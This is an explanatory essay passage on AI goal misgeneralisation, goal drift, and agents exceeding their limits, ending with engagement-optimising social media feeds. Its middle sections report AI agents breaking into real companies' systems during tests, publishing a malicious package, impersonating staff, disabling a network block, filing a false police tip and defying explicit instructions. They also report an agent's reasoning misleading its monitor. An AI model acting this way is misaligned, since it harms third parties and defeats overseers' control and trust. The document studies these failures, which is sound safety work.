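The agent might have learned to head for the end wall rather than to go right. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept going right. Their training method combines an actor, which chooses the moves, with a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. One reward had therefore produced two different wrong proxies in the same system, moving right in the actor and being near the wall in the critic. This suggests that inspecting one component may not be enough to find an agent's goal.

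It is also hard to predict which proxy an agent will pick up. In another of their experiments, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to fetch coloured shapes in small mazes, with either one target or two in succession, and then offered them 276 different pairs of objects. Shape generally influenced these agents' choices more than colour did.

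The choices were far from random. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second, even when the second rewarded an object that shared no features with the one rewarded first. Developers also train language models in several stages, often intending the later stages to correct the earlier ones. Because these were tiny maze agents, the result is only a reason to look for the same persistence in language models.

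### Keys, trees and longer runs

An agent can also learn to pursue a means as if it were the end. In Langosco and colleagues' keys-and-chests game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key it collected could earn a reward. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

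*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) described a case where only the agent changed the environment. It earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing and hardly at all when none were. The best policy was to spare trees when they were scarce. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that any improvement brought more reward. Once it became good, it usually cut down every tree and then went a long time with almost no reward before it learned to hold back. In versions where trees could not regrow after the last one fell, the agent still cut them all down, and no later learning could bring them back.

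A third game shows what can happen when an agent runs for longer than it did in training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent that earned reward for collecting apples and could pick up shields to protect itself from monsters. The training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around, so shields were worth having. In 200-step games, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. A developer who tested it only on short games would have missed this. An agent trained on 100-step games, which had seen what happens after the monsters are gone, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games.

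Shah and colleagues admit that they designed many of their examples to display the failure. The examples show that it can happen, but provide very little evidence of how often it would happen in systems that nobody designed to fail.

### Why competence makes it worse

Most software breaks in an unfamiliar situation, but an agent can also keep its skills and use them to pursue the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues compared these two kinds of failure in an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a guide. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did little. When they gave it a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed skilfully and collected one penalty after another, even though it could observe the rewards it had received. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random. An agent that keeps its skills can do more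 damage than a stuck one because it can reach bad outcomes that random movement would rarely produce. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* adds that better planning, the usual remedy, can backfire because it makes an agent with the wrong goal pursue that goal more effectively.

A badly written reward causes a different failure. Thorstad describes an agent that earned reward for having as few visibly unwatered tomatoes as possible. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. It scored very well, though anyone who read the reward carefully could have found the flaw. The CoinRun agent's reward had no flaw, but the agent scored badly once the coin had moved. Someone could notice the low score only by continuing to measure the reward after training, which is often impractical in real use.

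### The objection from understanding

Thorstad accepts that goals will sometimes misgeneralise but doubts that we can learn much about advanced agents from the failures of such simple ones. A system trained on text from nearly every field of human knowledge can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about the keys-and-chests strategy, it replied that collecting keys without opening chests would be counterproductive. He expects misgeneralisation to become rarer and milder as systems become more capable and meet more varied situations, much as it does in people. He builds on *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, in which the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that agents built on language models are easier to align because people can write their goals in ordinary language and read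 the resulting plans.

Nobody could tell the CoinRun agent to get the coin, but a language-model agent can receive that instruction, which is a good reason not to treat CoinRun as a forecast. However, Thorstad's test shows only that GPT-4o can describe the right behaviour, not what an agent built on it would do over hundreds of steps. Shah and colleagues had already found a small gap between what a language model could do and what it did. They prompted DeepMind's Gopher to give the value of an expression once it knew all the variables, and included ten examples, each with two unknowns. Asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" before giving the right answer. It had the instruction and could do the arithmetic, but it still followed the pattern in the examples. The case proves little about current models, because Gopher is several generations old and the examples all had the same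 form.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured the gap between ability and use directly. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

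One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement was noisy, but a model could measure as often as it liked. With four blocks to choose from, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm and a tower of the tallest two averages 17 cm. A model that could measure perfectly but built towers averaging 16 cm would score 0.5, because 16 cm is halfway between the two. The researchers tested each skill separately to estimate what a model would achieve if it made full use of its real, imperfect abilities.

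Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most did not use their abilities fully. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Encouragement in the prompt helped Gemini 2.0 Flash a little, but it still did not use its abilities fully.

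This weakens the step from understanding to action that Thorstad relies on. It also weakens the fear that models will pursue goals relentlessly, since these models did not do so even when the goal was to build a tower of blocks. Everitt and colleagues point out that they measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and that training may have instilled other goals, such as finishing promptly. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) suggests another possible explanation, that training on feedback may reward models for appearing correct when the task is unfinished. Behavioural scores cannot settle which explanation is right, so *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines them with an examination of the model's internal representations.

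### Goals that drift during a task

A language-model agent can also start with the right goal and depart from it later, which researchers call goal drift. This differs from goal misgeneralisation because the cause may lie in what the agent reads during the task, but it is a fair test of whether understanding an instruction is enough to keep an agent following it. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, ran agents through more than 100,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). All of the agents drifted more when the task was long, required them to adapt and put them under pressure to do something else.

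Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. The agent managed a simulated fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages and news urged it to cut emissions. The drift scale runs from 0 (the whole budget served the assigned goal) to 1 (the whole budget worked against it). Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, stayed at zero apart from minor fluctuations. Thorstad would predict this result, and his objection holds up well for an agent with a clear instruction and a clean record.

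Newer models resist drift less well when they take over another agent's work. Menon and colleagues gave them the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its goal and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually identified the correct goal but struggled to pursue it. In a harder variant, GPT-4o-mini first had to cut emissions for 32 steps as a means to an end and then switch to profit. Most of the models that took over recognised that profit was now the goal and put new money into profitable shares, but did not sell the environmental shares they already held. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps.

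Some of these failures may be misunderstandings. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the instructions stated that the budget included shares already held. Each stock-trading experiment also had only ten runs. But the models that named the right goal and failed to act on it are a problem for Thorstad's argument, because he treats the ability to explain a mistake as strong evidence that a system won't make it.

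Values learned in training can also override an instruction. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models on three pairs of competing values. Agents readily broke instructions that went against security or privacy but tended to follow instructions that protected them. Violations generally became more frequent as the work went on. This could be read as support for Thorstad, since most people would approve of the values the agents favoured. It is less reassuring for a company that has a legitimate reason for its instruction, or that checks compliance only at the start. The experiments included only limited analysis of causes, so they do not establish where in training the preference arose.

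### Steady pursuit or inconsistent error

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fail by steadily pursuing something wrong or by being inconsistent. They gave models each question at least 30 times and split the error into bias, which recurs across attempts, and variance, which changes between them. They measured incoherence as variance divided by total error, so 0 means a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about safety, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini.

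The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from inconsistency. Models tend to reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and inconsistency again accounted for more of the error in the longer ones. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the trend was noisy and, if anything, larger models were less consistent. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

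That is some of the best evidence that language models don't usually fail the way the CoinRun agent did, but it is weaker evidence that they can't. Incoherence is measured as a share of the error, so it can rise even as a model makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, and a small remaining bias could still do harm if it favoured dangerous actions. The tasks also had known right answers, and the researchers did not choose them to separate an intended goal from a proxy that had earned the same reward in training. The CoinRun agent would also have passed a test like that on its original levels, where the coin was at the end.

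## Instructions misread: Claude and Gemini agents on real systems

An agent that has learned the right goal, unlike the CoinRun agent, can still be wrong about what it is allowed to do to reach it, because it misjudges where it is or assumes permission that nobody gave. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Anthropic had looked for such cases after OpenAI announced that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

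Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents across six runs. The search missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident while gathering records for METR, which has agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. This review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

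### Four exercises that reached the internet

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information, the flag. The testing firm Irregular built the environments. Anthropic's prompts described each one as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompts did not specify which systems the models could attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in released products. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

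Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its intended target without finding the flag. It then searched for anything else belonging to the fictional company and found a real company with almost the same name. It attacked that company in four runs. In the most aggressive one, it downloaded users' records, deleted a user account and kept attacking until the system stopped responding.

Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry most Python software comes from, expecting the fictional company to install it. The model spent most of the run trying to open an account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. The package was online for less than an hour, but 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new software. One machine leaked login details,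 which the model used to enter that firm's database.

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the machine, it scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 cut off its own target by accident and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It tried seven more times. In the same run, it took control of an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information.

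The models all came across signs that these systems were real, but they interpreted them differently.

| Model | Sign that the systems were real | What the model concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The registry had protection against automated sign-ups, and outside machines installed the package | The internet was simulated, and the machines were scripted actors |
| Internal research model | A security certificate exactly matched the genuine one | The internet was a sealed replica, until a real company's name changed its mind |
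| Claude Opus 4.7 | The website was live and had 433 users | The company was real but part of the exercise |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | The machines looked as if they might be unrelated to the task | They were probably part of the exercise |

Mythos 5 at first correctly wrote that the sign-up page seemed like the real internet, and that uploading the package to the real registry would be an attack and not acceptable. It then abandoned this conclusion, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. A model's training data ends before anyone uses the model, so the correct date can look like the future.

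### An honest mistake or disregard of evidence

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the test set-up was more at fault than the models. There is a reasonable case for this view. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and good exercises contain realistic details, so those details were weak evidence that a target was real. The models had also been assigned to break into a system, and none pursued a goal of its own or tried to hide what it had done.

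Anthropic withdrew this interpretation in September. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. It now blames biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justify carrying on) and recklessness (persisting with a task even when that could cause harm).

In one of the tests behind this change, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real only three times, or after about 1% of its actions. But the copies didn't see the earlier context, which included the false statement that there was no internet access. A model told this could reasonably take real systems for simulated ones. The test is therefore weaker evidence than it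 looks, because some of the gap may reflect the model's trust in that statement.

Another experiment avoids this problem. Researchers returned to the point just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, added stronger evidence that the internet was real, and let the model continue many times. The model said the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45%, the same as before. If a false belief had caused the behaviour, weakening that belief should have changed how often the model acted this way.

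Only an outright statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from uploading the package by the original route. In 22% of those reruns, the model looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. Mythos 5 therefore responds to certainty that a system is real, but a strong possibility isn't enough to stop it. That is close to the ordinary meaning of recklessness, and in this model's case an honest mistake explains little beyond how the run began.

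The model's answers to questions support the same conclusion. Researchers paused the record at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, although evidence that the internet was real had accumulated in the meantime. The model also admitted possible harm more often when researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read (27%, compared with 13%). Output from tools that translate a model's internal activity into words suggested unspoken doubts, but such output can be false, and Anthropic treats it as weak evidence.

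Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In 89% of its answers it said the company was real, and in 75% it said it had authorisation. It reasoned that the website must be part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the right name. In reruns, it acted against the site about 69% of the time, and a record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading. A firmer note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

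Opus 4.7 would therefore respect a limit that someone pointed out, but it hardly ever looked for one. It raised ownership or permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it admitted every time that it had no permission.

The honest-mistake reading fits the internal research model best. It spent about 50,000 tokens working out whether the internet was real, and some of what it found suggested a simulation, such as implausibly fast replies. It also stopped when it recognised a real company, which in July gave Anthropic some hope that more advanced models behave better. But in reruns from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping it, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it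 might have continued indefinitely.

An agent's biased reasoning can also mislead the systems that monitor it. One of Anthropic's monitors, built on a Claude model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it was misled by Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated. When researchers hid the reasoning and showed only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The search of 481 million transcripts also relied on Claude, so its results warrant some caution, although it did find the Mythos 5 incident again.

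Mythos 5 also behaved this way in a British case that involved no accidental connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given it internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action by agents against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 15 of the 17 actions, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

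Google still defends the more lenient reading for its own model. In May 2026, Gemini entered three real companies' systems during another Irregular exercise. It guessed passwords in one case and used login details from a public repository in the other two, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*. Google says the model thought the sites were part of the test and stopped all three times. Itattributes the incident to "mistaken identity", not misalignment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). Stopping is much better than what Opus 4.7 did, but Google's conclusion depends on what Gemini believed, and Anthropic was also confident about its own model's beliefs until it ran its experiments.

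### An order never to stop

In three of the four Claude incidents, the model went after outsiders once it had failed to reach its target or the flag. In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company, designed an experiment around an impossible task. The company asked agents for the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and repeatedly ordered them never to stop or give up. Both organisations published accounts, which the Russian technology site AndreyEx summarises. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not independently confirm which model was involved.

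On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrators' login details and private evaluation records. (Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* puts the number of agents in the test at 80.) Epoch noticed the traffic and opened a "hotline" for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours, it counted 487 messages and 36,411 requests to a decoy it had prepared. Some agents posed as Epoch employees, and others as engineers or auditors who needed the results. Trajectory Labs discovered this when it read the agents' transcripts, and told Epoch the next morning.

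The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. By 23 October, some agents had recognised the copy and returned to the live site, and further blocks did not stop all of them from reaching its content. Epoch then agreed to more tests with internet access, starting on 26 October, and the agents sent over 65,000 further requests to the decoy. Trajectory Labs next moved the agents to environments with no internet connection and a mock control that appeared to block network access. The agents disabled this control in all three completed runs. The company suspended its safety tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*.

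Confusion about the setting can't explain much of this. Claude models mistook real systems for copies, but some of these agents could tell the copy from the original and went back to the original. A mistake about which websites belong to a task also doesn't explain why an agent would pretend to be an employee.

The stronger objection is that the researchers provoked the behaviour. An agent ordered never to give up on an impossible task has no acceptable way to finish, and few users would give that order. The press reports give no results for agents that did not receive the order, so they don't show how much it contributed. Trajectory Labs says it never told the agents to break in or impersonate anyone. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs admits to mistakes, including failing to get Epoch's authorisation beforehand and having too few safeguards.

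Anthropic's reruns partly supply the missing comparison, though with a different model. Researchers changed the internal research model's instructions to let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every rerun, it then gave up within four turns of losing its target. When researchers introduced the same option later, while the model was deliberating about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. Letting an agent stop without penalty seems to prevent a good deal of harm, especially if the agent has that option before it starts looking for alternatives.

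### Limits that nobody writes down

People leave most limits out of their instructions because they couldn't list them all. Someone who asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment doesn't add that it must not cancel another patient's booking to free a slot, or phone the clinic pretending to be a doctor. A capable agent will also find unacceptable methods that its user hasn't thought of. People rely on shared knowledge of law, custom and other people's interests to rule out such methods when they instruct each other, but an agent has to supply that knowledge itself.

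A capture-the-flag exercise makes this harder because the task is to break into computers, which is normally forbidden, and the agent has to work out how far that exception extends. If there really had been no internet access, every system the agent could reach would have been part of the exercise. By wrongly stating that there was none, Anthropic in effect gave the agent permission to attack any of them, though no one intended that.

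A general rule can replace the endless list, for example that only the systems named in the task are in scope. In July, Anthropic thought such a rule would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Its later tests make that doubtful for Mythos 5. Researchers built simulated exercises in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope, and in 82% of 150 runs the model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. The rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Whenever the models did serious harm in these tests, they also expressed the belief, correctly, that something about the situation was fake.

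An agent still has to interpret a rule, and biased reasoning can affect how it does so. In one simulated test, a model argued that publishing a package to a registry wasn't really attacking the registry. A rule can also have less effect as the agent works. Researchers replayed the moments around Mythos 5's harmful actions and inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped 90% of the time. It stopped 55% of the time when one turn of its own work followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. These reruns began in the middle of a bad run, so a rule given at the start might last longer. But the reminder's effect weakened within three turns, a small part of a run of nearly 1,900 actions.

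Anthropic disclosed further incidents on 9 October 2026. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company's agents had filed a false murder tip with Philadelphia police, submitted a federal government form after explicit instructions not to, and exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. The form was probably a visa application. Willison (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, and that none went any further.

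Submitting the form is the clearest case of disobedience, because the agents didn't need to know any custom or law to see that they shouldn't do it. The murder tip is closer to the opposite extreme, because hardly anyone would think to forbid it in advance. The state website's owner set a limit by charging for the data. The four Claude intrusions broke no limit in the prompts, since "no internet access" described the environment rather than prohibiting anything. The agents on Epoch's site also began by crossing limits that nobody seems to have spelled out. Trajectory Labs then moved them to a copy and set a limit in the network by blocking the way back, which some of them worked around.

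Better prompts can help when limits are unstated, but not when an agent finds reasons to break stated ones. Anthropic found a mild version of this in about 2% of episodes late in Mythos 5's training, in which the model recognised a constraint and then found a reason to act against it. The rate did not rise during training, so rewards were probably not teaching the habit directly.

One remedy is to train models on tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, and to reward them only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early versions of such tasks and one without. It released the one without, partly because employees found it much more usable and partly because Anthropic suspected the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these and similar tasks had a median score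 of 2 for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10.

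## Optimising for attention: social media feeds

Unlike the Claude and Gemini agents, which went beyond what their developers intended, a social media feed can do harm while working as intended, because its developers built it to increase a proxy for what people want. The evidence on feeds is also better than for most hazards of this kind, because researchers have run controlled experiments with thousands of ordinary users.

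A feed is a weak sort of agent. When someone opens the app, a ranking program scores the available posts and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. The score depends mostly on predicted engagement, such as how likely the person is to like, share, comment on or linger over the post. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's program predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet. TikTok's program reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video. A typical program multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results, so the people who set the weights decide what the feed optimises.

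### How Facebook and YouTube changed the measure

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product teams would shift their focus from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). The company also had a commercial reason for the change. Users had been commenting, liking and resharing less in late 2017, according to internal documents seen by Metz of CNN Business. Facebook responded with a metric, also called meaningful social interactions, that gave points for likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and took account of the relationship between the people involved.

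*How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a newsletter summary of leaked documents, lists some of the point values. A like was worth one point. As of January 2018, a reshare was worth five and a written comment between 15 and 30, depending partly on its length. Suppose a simplified feed uses these values and gives 15 points for any comment, friendly or hostile. Someone has a 30% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 2% chance of commenting on it and a 1% chance of resharing it, so the photo scores 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.65. The same person has a 5% chance of liking an insulting political post, a 6% chance of commenting on it and a 4% chance of resharing it, so the post scores 0.05 + 0.90 + 0.20 = 1.15. The post ranks above the photo, although the person is only one-sixth as likely to like it.

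The head of BuzzFeed, Jonah Peretti, complained about this in an email quoted in internal documents that The Wall Street Journal (2021) reviewed. A BuzzFeed list of things that white people say had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking the list or arguing about race, while its articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching anyone. Peretti had a stake in the matter because BuzzFeed's business depended on Facebook traffic. But Facebook's own researchers similarly found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage because it worked, according to Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021), which quotes the Journal's report.

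Facebook defended the change and blamed history for partisan divisions, according to the title of Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. The company has a point about some of the evidence. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019) reports that the tracking company NewsWhip found articles on divisive topics had risen on Facebook since the change, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the new ranking from everything else that happened in American politics that year. History is a weaker explanation for the publishers' behaviour, since they were responding to what the feed rewarded.

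In 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that people watched for longer over videos with more views. Ranking by views rewards misleading titles, because a view shows only that someone clicked. Watch time was a better proxy, since it counts against a video that people abandon after ten seconds. It was still imperfect, because someone who watches for three hours may be learning to repair a boiler or may have wanted to stop after the first hour.

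### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that in monetary policy, a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The usual version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

A small model shows how this happens. Suppose a post's engagement is the sum of its value, meaning what the user would want on reflection, and a hook, meaning anything else that holds attention, such as anger or suspense. Value and hook are independent. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is 1 point for value and 3 points for the hook. If both follow bell curves, then on average

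extra value per extra point of engagement = 1² / (1² + 3²) = 0.1

Hook accounts for the other nine tenths of each extra point of engagement. If a program picks the most engaging of 1,000 posts, that post will typically be about ten points above average in engagement but only one point above average in value. The most valuable of the 1,000 would be about 3.2 points above average in value. Ranking by engagement is still better for the user than picking at random, but the gain in value is less than a third of what picking the most valuable post would give.

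So far in this model, nobody is worse off than with a random feed. That can change if the hook also harms the user, for example through lost sleep or a bad temper. If each point of hook takes away 0.2 points of value, an extra point of engagement adds 0.1 points of value but takes away 0.18, so the user would be better off with less engagement. The gain and the loss are equal when each point of hook takes away one ninth of a point of value.

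The model also shows why a measure gets worse after someone adopts it. Suppose hooks at first vary as much as value does. An extra point of engagement then brings half a point of value, so engagement is a decent guide. Once the feed rewards engagement, publishers learn to write stronger hooks, and the spread of hooks grows to three times that of value. An extra point of engagement then brings only a tenth of a point of value. The publishers and parties that turned to outrage on Facebook were strengthening their hooks in this way. Other proxies can fail in the same way, including users' approval of a chatbot's answers.

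The weak point in this argument is the claim that what hooks people is separate from what they value. Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, and on that view someone who keeps reading angry posts wants angry posts. Researchers can test this by asking people about the posts they were shown.

### What users think of the posts they get

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared ranked and chronological tweets for 806 Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking program would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. Because the second list contains only tweets from accounts the person followed, the comparison separates the effect of ranking from the effect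 of following angry people.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Participants said the ranked tweets left them feeling worse about that side, by 0.17. They rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 higher overall when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, and they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 lower than the recent ones. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed.

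The overall result looks much like the model, with much more engagement and slightly more value. For political tweets the model is too optimistic, because ranking by engagement gave users a selection they themselves considered worse. Ranking by people's stated wishes would not produce an ideal feed either. When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by what people said they wanted, anger fell, but mainly because people saw fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards their own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The re-ranking used only about 20 tweets per person, half of them already picked by the engagement program, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

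### What a longer horizon adds

A program that scores one post at a time can do all of this. A program that optimises over several days can also gain by changing the person who will open the app tomorrow. Suppose a feed can treat a user in two ways:

| Strategy | Sessions today | Sessions tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the user | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Form a habit | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 |

An optimiser that counts only today's sessions serves the user, but one that also counts tomorrow's forms the habit. If each session tomorrow counts for a fraction *g* of a session today, forming the habit earns more reward whenever *g* is above 0.2. In both cases the reward is the number of sessions, and nobody has told the program to form habits. As in the hub example, the program takes a small loss now to reach a better position later.

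A longer horizon can also protect users. A misleading headline might bring 1.2 sessions today but only 0.5 tomorrow, because it annoys people. The one-day optimiser would use it, while the two-day optimiser would select the option that serves the user. A longer horizon therefore discourages tricks that drive people away, though it also rewards changes that bring them back.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes two ways a system that predicts clicks can become more accurate. It can get better at predicting its audience, or it can change the audience so that prediction becomes easier. It might drive away people who are hard to predict, or narrow the interests of those who stay. The paper defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change that an algorithm causes in its own incoming data. Some of these changes are welcome.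 For example, a collision alarm changes its data by preventing collisions.

A developer could try to remove the incentive by training the system only on immediate results. Krueger and colleagues tested this in a very simple game. In each round the agent can either cooperate or defect. If it defects, it gains half a point at once but loses a full point in the next round. An agent that cares only about the present should defect every time, and nearly all agents with ordinary training did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, giving up a reward now for a better one later. Each agent's own training still counted only the present reward, but selection between learners had reintroduced the incentive to pursue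 later rewards.

The same method had a similar effect in a simulated news service. Predictions became accurate sooner, while users' interests changed faster and further. This happened only among learners that were more than 60% accurate, so the weaker ones may not have been good enough to exploit the incentive. The simulation was built so that recommendations always changed users to some degree, and selection increased the change. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier choices, largely fixed the problem in the small game but not in the news service.

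This matters for real feeds because companies also select between ranking programs, which Milli and colleagues note are tested against one another to find those that keep users coming back. A program that predicts one click at a time may therefore do more to increase long-term use than its design suggests, although Krueger and colleagues did not test that.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders with an explicitly long horizon. Their simulated users' tastes could drift, and users with certain tastes chose less randomly, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. The researchers compared a recommender that optimised engagement only one step ahead with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise it over the whole interaction. They scored the items users picked separately against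 the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time (engagement) | Initial tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

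The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by shifting users' tastes towards one region. Judged by their original tastes, the content they now consumed had slightly negative value. Asking users whether they liked their feed would not have exposed the problem, because the feed suited their new tastes. A penalty for changing tastes cut engagement by about 30% and kept users' tastes much closer to what they would otherwise have been.

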